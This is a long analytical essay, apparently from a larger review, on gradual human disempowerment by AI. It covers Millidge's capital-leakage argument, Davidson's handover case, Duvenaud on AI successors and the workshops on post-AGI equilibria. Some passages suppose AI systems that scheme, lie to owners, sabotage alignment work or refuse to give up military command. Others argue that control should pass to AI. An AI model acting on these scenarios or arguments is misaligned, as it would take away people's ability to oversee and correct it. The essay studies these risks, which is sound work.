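Davidson accepted that governments would have less reason to serve citizens whose work had no value, but he could not see how the same process would remove the people at the top from power. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the most powerful governments, and he thought they could coordinate and respond to problems as they emerged.

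### Roger's request for a concrete story

Fabien Roger reached a similar view in the online discussion of the paper. He named three conditions that he thought would probably continue to hold:

- Developers can prevent their AI systems from lying egregiously or tampering with measurements.
- No powerful society gives highly productive AI systems strong property rights before it is fairly confident that they share human values.
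- No war breaks out that could destroy humanity or consume all its resources indefinitely.

Roger was not especially confident about the first condition. He put the chance that AI capable of replacing people would scheme against them at perhaps 20%, and thought AI might lie egregiously even without scheming. But he thought that if all three conditions held, owners would know what their AI systems were doing and could change how they used them. Politicians would see when policies were going badly wrong, and people could still choose what to watch and read. He agreed that if any condition failed, the feedback loops described in the paper would make it hard to restore.

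One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any condition failing completely. He expected the restriction on AI rights to give way first. He also said he knew very little about what the companies he owned shares in were doing, and suspected that many chief executives did not understand most of what happened in their own companies.

Roger didn't think such ignorance mattered much. Shareholders already know little about the companies they own, yet the companies mostly act in their interests, which is why people are happy to buy shares. If shareholders wanted to fill the world with "happy lizards" or fund art, they probably could. They might lose their purchasing power if a government taxed them heavily and spent everything on AI projects that produced only more AI, but Roger thought somebody would have to get rich along the way, perhaps the shareholders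 or some corrupt politicians.

He asked for a simple caricature in which each step was plausible and AI ended up colonising the stars in pursuit of values that no human endorsed, while the last people slowly starved. He wondered why a politician in such a world couldn't win an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues of AI gods. He also asked why, if the media had brainwashed a tenth of the population into preferring the statues, everyone else wouldn't notice.

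This was a fair request. Critch and Russell's production web comes close to meeting it, but Roger and Davidson could count its companies' objectives as misaligned. A story without that flaw would need a reason why the owners' AI kept working for someone else or for no one.

### Landowners and industrialists

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, the AI researcher Beren Millidge had already offered an answer to Roger's question about shareholders. Like Duvenaud, he compared humanity to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but he also tried to explain why the aristocracy fell behind. The new economy needed huge investments in railways, canals and factories, and this should have favoured landowners. Yet over the next 100 to 200 years they went from dominating society to being a minor force at best.

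Millidge's first explanation is that the valuable kind of capital changed. Farmland produced a fairly predictable return, while factories were riskier but could grow much faster. Landowning families had money to invest, but owning land did not help them choose which inventors to back. AI might similarly create new forms of capital, such as computing power or digital minds, and today's wealth could be hard to convert into them.

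Index funds are only a partial remedy because they buy shares in many established companies, while Millidge points out that much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from companies that don't exist yet. Many industrialists began with a small loan for one factory or mine and expanded by reinvesting their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Even today, no fund can invest in every start-up.

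Landowners also lacked information about industry. A landlord who knew how much wheat a field would produce could charge the tenant almost everything he didn't need to live on. If somebody wanted the same field for a cotton mill, the landlord had little idea how profitable the mill would be, so he might accept a good price by farming standards while the mill owner kept most of the gains. Millidge expects human investors to know even less about businesses that AI creates and runs.

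He then argues that any such leakage compounds. Even if the original owners lose only 1% of the new value to newcomers, the newcomers can invest it, and the original owners' share shrinks in each round of growth. A simple version shows how much the rate matters. Suppose that all capital grows at the same rate, but a fraction *l* of the old owners' gains leaks to newcomers. Each time the economy doubles, the old owners' share falls to

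new share = old share × (1 − *l*/2)

With a leak of 1%, the economy would have to double about 138 times before incumbents' share of it fell by half, which is more growth than any physical economy could plausibly achieve. With a leak of 50%, their share would fall to about 6% of its original size after ten doublings. Millidge thinks incumbents probably keep less than half of new value in practice. His argument is strong if that remains true, but a small leak would not be the disaster he suggests.

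His last point is that shareholders might lose control of companies long before they lost their shares, if the managers were AI systems that thought faster and cooperated more easily than people. Shareholders spread their money across many companies and have little reason to study any one of them, while managers know their company well and care a great deal about it.

Someone in the later discussion with Davidson brought up the legal restrictions that then kept most people from investing in the leading AI companies. Another participant replied that the same restrictions would apply at least as strongly to AI systems. The restrictions would therefore help the people with access to the best investments, which would again concentrate power.

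The Industrial Revolution was similar. The wealth that aristocrats failed to capture went mainly to other people, so one group of humans overtook another, but humanity as a whole lost nothing. For Millidge's argument to apply to everyone, AI systems must be able to keep the wealth that humans fail to capture. He assumes independent AI agents that can trade and save for themselves, and his proposed remedy is to prevent such agents from existing. One commenter argued that aligned AI would change the comparison completely, because if aristocrats held half the capital, it would be as though half of all industrialists and workers were devoted to making them richer.

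Readers also disagreed about what happened to the aristocrats. One said that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the survivors and leaves out the French royal family, the Qing dynasty and many others who lost everything. A third noted that eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles, around 2% of its population, so today's British peers are a tiny and unusual sample. One reader asked for figures on what became of a typical landowning family, but nobody had any. The comparison is therefore a useful warning that an established class can miss out on a new source of wealth, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

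Millidge did not expect people to be poor, let alone to starve as they do in Roger's caricature. He thought that people with capital could become much richer while their share of the economy shrank, and that the welfare state might support others for a long time. This disempowerment would be relative and would take decades or centuries.

### Property that only the state can protect

Kulveit agreed with Millidge that investing in a changing economy is difficult, but added that property is less secure than it looks in Britain or America. He said that relying on property, or on a tax on AI, would make the state a "more load-bearing" part of society.

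Davidson asked why this would be any more true than it is today, when property already depends completely on the state. The best reply, given on Kulveit's behalf, was that someone who loses his savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension might.

The household budgets below are hypothetical. Both households have the same income and spending, and their investments return 5% a year. The budgets leave out taxes.

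| | Household with jobs | Household living on capital |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | $100,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Yearly wages | $60,000 | $0 |
| Yearly return on savings | $5,000 | $65,000 |
| Total yearly income | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| Yearly spending | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Income after losing all savings | $60,000 | $0 |
| Yearly balance after the loss | $10,000 surplus | $50,000 shortfall |

The working household could rebuild its savings in a little over eight years. The other household starts out 13 times richer, but after the loss it cannot buy food and has no income to recover with. Even if the state took only half its capital, the household would have to spend some of the rest each year and would run out after about 21 years.

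This answers Davidson's question well. The state enforces property rights in both cases, but wages limit what a family can lose when it fails to. He had pointed out that many people would own capital and not need government payments. They would still need the government to leave their capital alone.

Davidson proposed that the state tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns, so that families would depend less on payments from year to year. A later government could still confiscate these investments, as it could shares in automated companies, and by then people might have no wages to live on while they fought it.

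The argument about wages is therefore a strong reason to expect most people to become less secure. But somebody would presumably direct the state that took their property, so everyone would lose power only if officials also lost control of the state.

Kulveit thinks everyone could lose power, including people in government, for much the same reason that he gave Greenblatt: the state's AI might be loyal to the institution instead of to anyone in it. If the American government's AI served the government as a whole, he argued, people would end up approving its decisions without any real power. If it answered personally to the president, the republic would become a dictatorship, and he expected both citizens and the rest of the government to resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice that an AI serving the whole government was pushing them aside, and change its goals. He also asked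 why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's two cases are also not the only possibilities, since an AI could answer to several branches of government that check one another, as officials do now.

### Kings who kept their titles

Duvenaud and Kulveit both used kings to show that formal power can outlast real power. Duvenaud asked Wiblin how a king who began with absolute authority and owned everything could end up as a figurehead with little freedom to act and only a small part of the country's wealth. Kulveit's example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. In about the thirteenth century, when its earliest predecessors operated, the king had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the proceeds. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer sets them or decides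 how the money is spent.

If this can happen to a king, it could happen to shareholders. People might own all the AI companies on paper and still have no say in what the companies do with the money.

A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power so quietly. Charles I tried to overrule Parliament and was executed. James II tried again and was deposed, and the French then executed Louis XVI. British kings gave up the rest of their power peacefully because they had seen what happened to those who refused. Cartwright, in *Charles I of England*, likewise traces the civil wars, the king's execution and the abolition of the monarchy in 1649 to Charles's refusal to compromise with Parliament. The commenter thought the equivalent would be for AI systems to overthrow some governments by force, after which others surrendered, which is much closer to a takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

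The objection is largely right about how the monarchy's decline began, but some of the later losses were peaceful. Queen Anne was the last British monarch to refuse to approve a bill, in 1708, and George III exchanged the income from most Crown lands for a fixed allowance in 1760, decades before the French Revolution. Still, people remembered the execution of Charles I, so the threat of force may have mattered even when nobody used it.

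The same commenter suggested that persuasion also played a part. Most of the best writers were commoners, and their work sometimes convinced kings and aristocrats that the people should have more power. AI that produced the most engaging books and videos could similarly persuade people to hand over power. But the court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire partly because no supporter of the aristocracy was as witty. With AI, even groups with only 1% of the money might make their case about as entertainingly as their opponents, and people would probably prefer the side that favoured them.

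Another commenter pointed out that medieval kings had never been as powerful as they claimed. They depended on landowners and nobles, who accepted the crown partly because it settled their disputes, and who could remove a king they disliked. This fits the broader argument that institutions serve the people they need. The example shows that owners can keep their titles and lose control, but the kings' power passed to other people, first nobles and then parliaments and voters, so it is not a precedent for humans losing control altogether.

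### Why good institutions might not keep one another good

Davidson also asked why the economy, the state and culture, which start in fairly good condition, would make one another worse instead of keeping one another good. As he understood the paper, people first lose economic power and then lack the means to defend their influence over politics and culture. He reasoned that if people kept their wealth, they could use it to protect that influence.

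Krueger replied that Davidson had examined the economy too much in isolation. Krueger was most worried about the spread of the idea that people should hand as much power as possible to AI, as quickly as possible. People could adopt this idea while they were still rich and then use their money and votes to give power away. The changes in culture, the economy and politics would then reinforce one another. He agreed that culture and the economy were closely connected, but saw no reason why they couldn't both go wrong.

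Davidson accepted that culture could shift in this way without people losing their wealth first, probably because of ordinary economic competition. But he thought this was better described as pressure to hand power to misaligned AI than as three systems making one another worse. If AI represented people's interests, letting it make more decisions might be harmless or even good.

Krueger insisted that his story did not depend on misalignment, because people could sacrifice the long term for the short. A businessman might accept a deal that made him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let his AI take over his domain and do as it pleased. Others, even those who cared about what happened afterwards, would then have to accept similar deals to keep up. This is at least the beginning of the story Roger wanted, since it explains why powerful people would knowingly give up control. It doesn't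 explain why the businessman couldn't get most of the same advantage from an AI that kept serving his wishes.

As in his exchange with Greenblatt, Krueger's underlying objection was that people would have to give up too much for safety, so they would use misaligned systems even if somebody knew how to align them. This puts his view closer to Davidson's than their exchange suggests. Both think competition could push people to use misaligned AI, but Krueger considers this much more likely.

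### Davidson's strongest version

Davidson then tried to write the most convincing story he could in which everyone lost power. He avoided having a small elite gain power first, because he thought it would be hard to explain how that elite then lost it. His story has about 20 leading AI companies in several competing parts of the world, and hundreds more that adapt their models for customers.

The AI systems in the first version are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power, and people who use them gain a competitive advantage. Culture changes to justify using them. People decide there is nothing wrong with an AI using some resources for its own purposes, even making paperclips. They become more sympathetic to AI rights and to the view that AI should succeed humanity, and they claim not to care what happens in 20 years. Most prefer AI that plays down the dangers, and they treat anyone who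 warns them as a political enemy.

A sensible minority invests its money and tries to keep some control. But its members are reluctant to found AI companies, and those who do often adopt their competitors' beliefs. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent systems that take more than 99% of the value for their own ends. People are still alive, but almost all of the universe's resources go to things that no human values.

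Hundreds of executives and officials could still try to stop this. In the story, they distrust one another too much to make a deal, and they cannot check one another's AI without exposing their own secrets. They also have little personal reason to act, because they are not going to die. Davidson found it harder to believe that people would fail to coordinate if everyone's life were at stake.

He also doubted that AI would remain only somewhat misaligned. Millions of AI researchers, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, would have years to work on the problem. If they were reasonably well aligned, they should be able to make their successors better. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. His story therefore works only if alignment keeps getting harder as AI becomes more capable, or if people lose interest in alignment. He considered this coherent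 but thought such enormous cultural changes unlikely, partly because culture often changes as older generations die, and people in this future would live a very long time. A critic replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die.

In the second version, researchers have solved alignment, but companies don't sell truthful AI because it makes them look bad and customers prefer flattery. Governments want AI that approves of their policies. Companies may even deceive themselves about what they are selling, so their own staff have no honest system to consult. A few people who want the truth could still have AI invest for them and preserve their share of the world's wealth. But if that share is less than 1%, they preserve very little, and they could lose a vote on how humanity should use the rest.

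Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still didn't consider it a large risk. AI has to be truthful when people can check its answers, and that might make it truthful about other things. Employees would also have strong reasons to want an honest model, and companies could run one internally without selling it. Even so, he had conceded something important to the other side, because his argument and Greenblatt's both rely on people getting honest advice from AI. In this story, people don't get it even though companies know how to provide it.

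## The view that handing decisions to AI could be good

Davidson doubted both that everyone would lose power to AI and that giving up power would always be bad. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he complained that Kulveit and colleagues seemed to treat any transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. He defends handover, in which people deliberately give decision-making power to AI systems, because he thinks aligned AI could look after people better than they look after themselves. Other supporters think AI systems may matter morally as much as people do, so that humans have no special claim to be in charge. Someone could accept either view and reject the other.

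### Better decisions than people make

Davidson's argument has roughly these steps:

1. What matters about a decision is whether it is good for people, or is what they would have wanted. Who makes it does not matter.
2. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so they make many bad decisions.
3. Well-aligned AI could be much better than people in all these respects.

On this view, people should let AI make most decisions once there is strong evidence that it is well aligned, and refusing could then be "a grave mistake".

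Davidson compared human decision-makers in such a world to a 10-year-old making big decisions. Duvenaud had used a similar comparison to explain why employers would stop trusting people with important work, and Davidson thinks the employers would be right. He adds that handover could increase people's effective control, because they would get more of what they want. Residents who hate floods will probably have fewer of them if an engineer, rather than the mayor, designs the town's drains.

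By "well aligned", Davidson means much more than not trying to kill everyone. Like Greenblatt's, his argument needs AI that serves people's considered interests.

Duvenaud agrees with much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that in a good future people would probably hand over most decisions to AI eventually. His condition was that if the AI asked people whether they approved of how it had been running things, they would think about it and give it "two thumbs up". He also said a machine government that still needed people wouldn't scare him much, and that he would be far more scared of a human government that didn't need them.

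Davidson and Duvenaud differ mainly over how power would pass to AI. Davidson imagines people examining the evidence and then choosing. Duvenaud accepts that if everyone received vastly better AI on the same day and asked it what to do for the good of humanity, the results would probably be very good. But he expects AI to improve gradually, to spread roughly according to how powerful people already are, and to serve mostly their private interests. A firm might replace its finance director with AI because its rivals have, without considering whether AI should run the economy. So even if Davidson is right about handover, the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could still be bad, because competition would transfer power before anyone had the evidence he asks for.

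### Taking power back

How much evidence people should demand depends on whether they could undo a mistake. Suppose that a successful handover is worth 1, a permanent failure is worth 0, and keeping people in charge is worth *h*. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is well aligned, and *r* the probability that people could reverse a failed handover and return to where they started. On average, handing over is worth *p* + (1 − *p*)*rh*. This is more than *h* if

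*p* > *h*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *rh*)

If *h* is 0.8 and a mistake would be permanent, people should be at least 80% sure of the AI before handing over. If they would have a 90% chance of undoing the mistake, being 29% sure is enough. The numbers are illustrative, and the formula leaves out the option of waiting. People who keep control this year can still hand it over next year, when they know more. That favours delay, unless delay would do great harm, such as deaths from diseases that AI could have cured.

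Some handovers to AI are easier to reverse than others. A city that lets AI control its traffic lights can go back to fixed timers in an afternoon. A country that let AI direct its air traffic, and whose last human controllers had retired ten years earlier, would have to ground its planes while it trained new controllers. To keep the option of taking decisions back, people would have to keep paying for skills they hardly used, which competition would discourage. They would also need the physical means to enforce their decision, and an AI that commanded an automated army could refuse to give up command.

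People must also be able to tell when something has gone wrong. Duvenaud's "two thumbs up" is a weak safeguard, because an AI that produced most of the news and entertainment might persuade people to approve of almost anything. They would need a source of information that the AI did not control.

Even with good safeguards, reversibility can conflict with other goals for a handover. Duvenaud thinks societies should write the principles that govern AI behaviour as carefully as they write national constitutions. He expects that politicians will otherwise add lines telling the AI to favour whichever group they are courting. Wiblin pointed out that countries protect their constitutions by making them hard to change. Making an AI's principles similarly hard to change would keep factions from rewriting them, but it would also preserve any mistakes.

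Wiblin also described a proposal in which America and China would inspect an AI, confirm that it had no secret loyalties, and give it enough military power to enforce an agreement between them indefinitely. The handover might prevent a war, but it would not work if either country could easily take its power back, because each could trust the agreement only if the other could not cancel it.

### Whether influence matters in itself

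Davidson's argument also assumes that only the quality of decisions matters. If a guardian chose a woman's job, home and friends so well that she was happier than if she had chosen for herself, many people would still think she had lost something important. Davidson also cares about what people would have wanted, so he could reply that a good guardian would let her make her own choices if she wanted to. That seems right, but it limits how much people should hand over, because aligned AI would then have to leave many decisions to people even when it could make better ones.

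People happily leave decisions to pilots and surgeons, and an ordinary voter in a large country already has almost no influence over its government. If influence is valuable in itself, most of the value probably lies in people governing themselves together rather than in each person's tiny share.

Duvenaud mostly defends influence as a means to an end. In the interview, Wiblin suggested that people might lose control and still get the future they wanted by coincidence, but asked why they should leave it to chance. Duvenaud agreed. On this view, influence is insurance, and people need less of it as the evidence that AI is aligned improves. People who care only about outcomes might see no loss in a comfortable life with no say in anything important, but those who value self-government for its own sake would consider it a serious loss and object to a handover even if the evidence were perfect.

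### Successors who matter as much as people

Some people would welcome AI successors even if humans did not benefit. Daniel Faggella, who interviewed Duvenaud for The Trajectory's *What are Humans Even Good For in Five Years?*, runs a podcast about how to define and create a "worthy successor" to humanity. The case for giving successors control goes roughly like this:

1. How much a being matters depends on things like whether its life can go well or badly, and not on its species.
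2. Future AI systems may have lives that can go well or badly, and there may be far more of them than people.
3. If so, their interests may matter as much as people's, and more in total.

Conclusion: people have no special claim to control the future, and it might go better if AI systems controlled it.

The second premise is uncertain, because nobody knows whether AI systems can have experiences. But even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Children matter as much as adults, but nobody concludes from this that children should run the country. The premises also imply that people's interests still count, so starving billions of people would be a terrible harm that any successor would have to make up for.

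Wiblin suggested that most people might use AI systems for their own purposes and ignore the systems' welfare, perhaps for ever. Someone who expected this might want AI to take control to prevent it. This is a much better argument, since it gives a reason why moral standing should lead to power.

Duvenaud thought it would be a happy coincidence if handing control to AI were the best way to prevent mistreatment. Human civilisations have kept slaves, and they may now be creating AI that deserves rights it doesn't have. But he saw no reason to expect an AI civilisation to be more enlightened, and thought it might create lesser AI systems and treat them badly. This is a good answer to anyone who would let competition choose humanity's successors, but it is less convincing against someone who would choose particular AI systems for their good values. Duvenaud would then ask whether competition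 might later change those values.

He also argued that people do not have to settle the question now. If they stay in charge and eventually decide that some new kind of being would make the future wonderful, they can create it then. He said it would be very surprising if the best possible world required everyone now alive to die. This is probably his strongest argument for human control, but it assumes that people would recognise what they owed to AI systems and act on it, and Wiblin's imagined critic expects that they would not.

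A common objection to keeping people in charge is that they might entrench their own moral mistakes. Nobody today would want the values of a thousand years ago to have become permanent, so future beings may be glad to escape ours. Duvenaud called this "a moral optical illusion". If people measure progress by closeness to their own values, the past will always look worse the further back they go, and the future will also look worse as values move away from theirs.

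Wiblin replied that this depends on there being no moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, which is Duvenaud's view. If there are such facts, freezing morality in the year 1000 would have preserved people's errors, just as freezing science then would have. Duvenaud answered that moral facts wouldn't help unless the successors cared about them, and he expects that by default the successors would care about growth. He wants to lock in human values, but only broad ones, and he said that someone who values moral progress could lock that in. This would allow much of the change his critics want.

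Duvenaud's other reason is more personal. The thought of another race running the Earth in a thousand years does not immediately bother him, but then he thinks of his children and their descendants, and asks on which day somebody kills, starves or replaces them. There may be no such day, because a population can also shrink when people choose to have fewer children. He described himself as "pretty morally confused", and thought that with more reflection he might become happier about machines inheriting the universe.

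### Why the idea might spread even if it is false

Duvenaud expects arguments for replacing people to become popular because they support growth. Governments and companies that want to grow would see unemployed humans as "meddlesome parasites" who demand a large share of the economy. Supporters of AI could call those demands speciesist, or unfairly biased towards one species, and making them might become illegal in practice. A family that kept its acre of land when digital minds could use it would look "criminally decadent", and people might call its members "legacy" humans.

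He also thinks many people will want to join the winning side. Those with poor prospects may campaign for the rights of their AI companions, while technology executives ally themselves with AI by building it. Anyone who stands up for human values may seem backward. He also discussed why aligning AI to humanity may become unpopular in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*.

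Duvenaud's early example was OpenAI's attempt to retire its GPT-4o model in August 2025. Many users had formed intense relationships with the model, and the company kept it available after their outcry. This shows that people can become attached enough to an AI system to demand resources for it, but not that they think AI should replace them. Duvenaud said it was not an example of disempowerment, since people had got what they wanted.

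None of this refutes the case for successors, because an idea can spread by being useful to powerful institutions and still be true. Duvenaud greatly admires freedom, and he credits growth with its spread in the West. If usefulness to growth discredited a moral view, it would discredit his liberalism too.

The explanation does give a reason to ignore the idea's popularity, because support for an idea is not evidence for it if the idea would win that support whether or not it was true. But the same caution applies to the opposite view. Duvenaud acknowledged that people have strong incentives not to ask whether machines are suffering while the machines do useful work, and that campaigners for AI rights might turn out to be right. His account of incentives is therefore best taken as a warning against deciding the question by majority opinion, especially in a culture that AI largely produces.

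### The dispute of November 2026

By late 2026, leaders of AI companies were publicly arguing about handing authority to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, that some Anthropic employees believed humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and did not say how many employees held this view.

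It also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both spoken in favor of human control without naming Anthropic.

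Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, but Axios stood by its report. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek) that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security, which conflicts with Davidson's assumption that only the quality of decisions matters.

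Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car but less clear for a government office. An AI that decides whether one person qualifies for a disability benefit is completing a task, but an AI that decides every case in the country is also making policy, even though nobody voted to let it govern. Gradual disempowerment could happen entirely through such tasks.

People in the dispute also confused expecting a handover with wanting one, though an employee who expects it may dread it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball telling a Harvard audience in October that people in the industry share an intuition that AI will take charge, which they consider inevitable rather than good.

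Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that support for handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing. Williams meant handover to a single all-powerful AI with ultimate control over humanity's future, which is far more than letting AI drive cars. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, was more worried that the companies had nothing better to offer. He thought every alternative he had seen, except not building superintelligence at all, was either worse than handover or too unstable to last, and he wished someone would come up with a better plan.

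## The workshops on whether a good and stable outcome exists

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues admitted that nobody had a concrete plan for stopping the process. They also lacked a convincing picture of how very capable AI could become part of society while people kept real influence over it. Since 2025, Duvenaud and several of his co-authors have been looking for a better plan, mostly by inviting people from other fields to help. The workshops took up several of the partial remedies suggested in the paper.

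### Four kinds of remedy

The remedies are to measure how much influence people have lost, limit AI's influence, strengthen human influence, and learn how to align whole societies. Measuring the loss matters because people have to notice it before they can respond.

Governments could limit AI's influence by requiring a person to approve certain decisions, keeping AI out of some kinds of work, or forbidding AI systems to own assets. They could also tax AI revenue progressively and use some of the money to subsidise human participation in important industries. Public disapproval of unaccountable AI would also help.

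Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because they sacrifice some of what AI could produce, and the more they sacrifice, the more people gain by evading them. Suppose a country requires human loan officers to approve every business loan, and a bank could save $2 million a year by having its officers sign whatever the AI recommends. If the bank has a one in ten chance each year of being caught and fined $50 million, cheating would cost it an average of $5 million a year in fines, so it obeys. Once better AI raises the saving to $20 million, the bank gains by cheating, even though the law and its enforcement have not changed. The government could raise the fine, but it would have to keep raising it as AI improved.

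Limits also work badly if only some countries adopt them. A country that gives up part of AI's economic benefit to keep its people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. States whose people have the least power could then end up with the strongest economies. International agreement could prevent this, and in the meantime limits might allow time to find a better solution.

The paper suggests strengthening people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, and through AI delegates that could argue for a person's interests as fast as other AI systems make decisions. Lawmakers could require AI-written laws to be simple enough for people to understand. Conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy, might help voters anticipate problems. But more influence is not always better. A direct democracy might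 serve its citizens worse in the long run, because a state that follows every change in public opinion has less protection when the culture changes for the worse.

The last remedy is research into what Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment", which means preserving human values and agency in a society of many people, institutions and AI systems. The knowledge needed to do this is still largely missing, so it is not yet much of a remedy. Kulveit and colleagues think the research might draw on ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems. The other three remedies partly depend on it, since people need some idea of what they are trying to preserve.

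### Why a good outcome must also be stable

A post-AGI equilibrium is a social arrangement after AGI that persists because no actor able to upset it would gain by doing so. Driving on the left in Britain is an everyday equilibrium. A motorist who switched to the right alone would gain nothing and risk a fatal crash, so the rule needs little enforcement. An agreement among fishing fleets to catch fewer fish is more fragile, because each fleet does best if it catches more while the others hold back. It can still be an equilibrium if somebody watches the fleets and punishes cheats heavily enough.

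An equilibrium can be bad. A dictator with an obedient automated army might rule for centuries even if almost everyone would be better off without him, because they could not remove him. Good arrangements can also be unstable. One government might pay everyone a generous basic income, and the next might spend the money on something else. Today voters and workers can fight back and perhaps recover what they lost. If people no longer had that power, even one such loss might be permanent.

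AGI could also destabilise long-lasting arrangements. If democracy survives partly because states need educated and willing workers, it may stop being an equilibrium once states no longer need them. In their announcement of the first workshop, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers hoped to learn "which positive equilibria are stable, if any".

### The first meeting, in Vancouver

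The first workshop took place in Vancouver on 14 July 2025, alongside ICML, the conference that had accepted the shorter version of the paper. Four of the paper's six authors, Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit, organised it (Schaeffer 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). The Schwartz Reisman Institute supported the event, and its account, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, links to recordings, most of them five to eight minutes long. Joe Carlsmith and Richard Ngo gave longer keynotes. Among the shorter talks, Morgan MacInnes and Liam Patell disagreed about whether competition makes states treat their citizens worse, and Tianyi Qiu presented a study of how AI and human writing influence each other.

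#### Carlsmith on whether goodness can compete

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked whether people with good values can compete with rivals who care only about power. He gave a longer version of the talk in San Francisco the same month. His *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* sets out the argument in stages.

He began by conceding that people will not be able to compete as workers in the long run. He pointed out that the hope that customers will always prefer human priests and poets assumes the customers are humans who still have money. But he does not think losing the competition for work settles the matter, because labour can be separate from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a security guard, for example, the guard's labour serves the parent's values. AI could similarly do all the work in the service of people's values.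 Greenblatt expects roughly this future, although Carlsmith finds it strange and doubts that values and abilities can be separated so neatly.

Even then, good values might be a disadvantage in themselves. Carlsmith pointed out that this disadvantage would remain even if the alignment tax fell to zero, because it comes from what the owner wants. An AI that must never lie is at a disadvantage against one that lies whenever lying helps it, even if both are perfectly aligned. He considers this the clearest explanation of why gradual disempowerment would still be frightening after researchers had solved alignment.

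Carlsmith then separated two problems that people often confuse. In an arms race, both sides spend more on weapons than they would like, so both have a reason to want an agreement to stop. Such agreements are hard to reach, but better technology may make promises easier to verify. He is fairly optimistic about problems of this kind.

He is more worried about rivals that do not want an agreement, such as "locusts", beings that want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. Christiano's strategy-stealing argument works quite well against an AI that wants paperclips, because that AI has to save resources to make paperclips later, just as people have to save for whatever they value. Both would rather not waste resources in a race. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. People could not copy this without destroying what they were competing for, and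 they could not bargain with the locust because it wants to burn the resources.

A small difference in growth is enough to cause trouble. Suppose that locusts hold 1% of all resources and grow by 5% a year, while everyone else holds 99% and grows by 3%, perhaps because they spend more on things they enjoy. The two groups draw level after

t = ln(99) / ln(1.05/1.03) ≈ 239 years

| Years from the start | Locusts' share of resources |
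|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 6% |
| 200 | 32% |
| 239 | 50% |
| 300 | 76% |
| 400 | 96% |

If the locusts began with 0.01% instead of 1%, they would still draw level after about 479 years, so a hundredfold reduction at the start would only double the wait. Bostrom's hobbyists and the cautious teams in Krueger's argument with Greenblatt fall behind in the same way.

The table shows shares, however, and a smaller share is not always a loss. After 239 years of 3% growth, everyone else would be more than a thousand times richer than at the start. They would be worse off only if resources ran out or the locusts could take what they had. Both depend on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, which at this scale depends partly on the physics of space travel.

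One reader of Carlsmith's transcript thought there was about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage, because distances in space are so great that whoever reached a star first could protect it with few resources, while an attacker would have to send far more. On this view, doing nothing about locusts would lose perhaps 20% of the future's value. Another reader replied that the most efficient structures in space might be too big to dodge an attack, so defending them would take a lot of resources. Carlsmith said that people often tell him confidently that space warfare favours defence, but he was plainly unconvinced. Nobody in the exchange had much evidence, so these percentages are little more than intuitions.

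Locusts are also an extreme case, and Carlsmith listed more ordinary ways in which good values might be a handicap. Good people may have to protect frail human bodies, which gives their enemies an easy target. They may take time to consider whether a successful strategy causes suffering, while a rival does not. They may also devote more resources to ensuring that their successors share their values. He was unimpressed by the reply that liberal democracies have outcompeted dictatorships, because this covers only about a century and a few of the possible political systems.

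One remedy is to prevent the dangerous kind of competition, for example by forbidding anyone to create locusts or by limiting how fast anyone may reproduce, settle space or build weapons. Carlsmith thinks this would be frightening in its own right. He compared it to the myth of Cronus, who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. An authority strong enough to stop every new rival could become a tyranny or prevent all growth and discovery. It would also need extraordinary foresight, since locusts might arise without anybody designing them. Agents that first want resources for some purpose may come to want them for their own sake, and competition would favour those that do.

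How much people should risk to prevent this depends on how bad a world of locusts would be. Carlsmith did not want to exaggerate how bad, because locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if consciousness comes with any sufficiently sophisticated mind, they would be conscious. Their world might also be as varied as a rainforest. He was less hopeful about kindness, saying that cooperation may benefit equals but that people are not nice to the weak. He concluded that unrestrained competition could plausibly be terrible, and that the best futures would need a good deal of restraint, at least on locusts.

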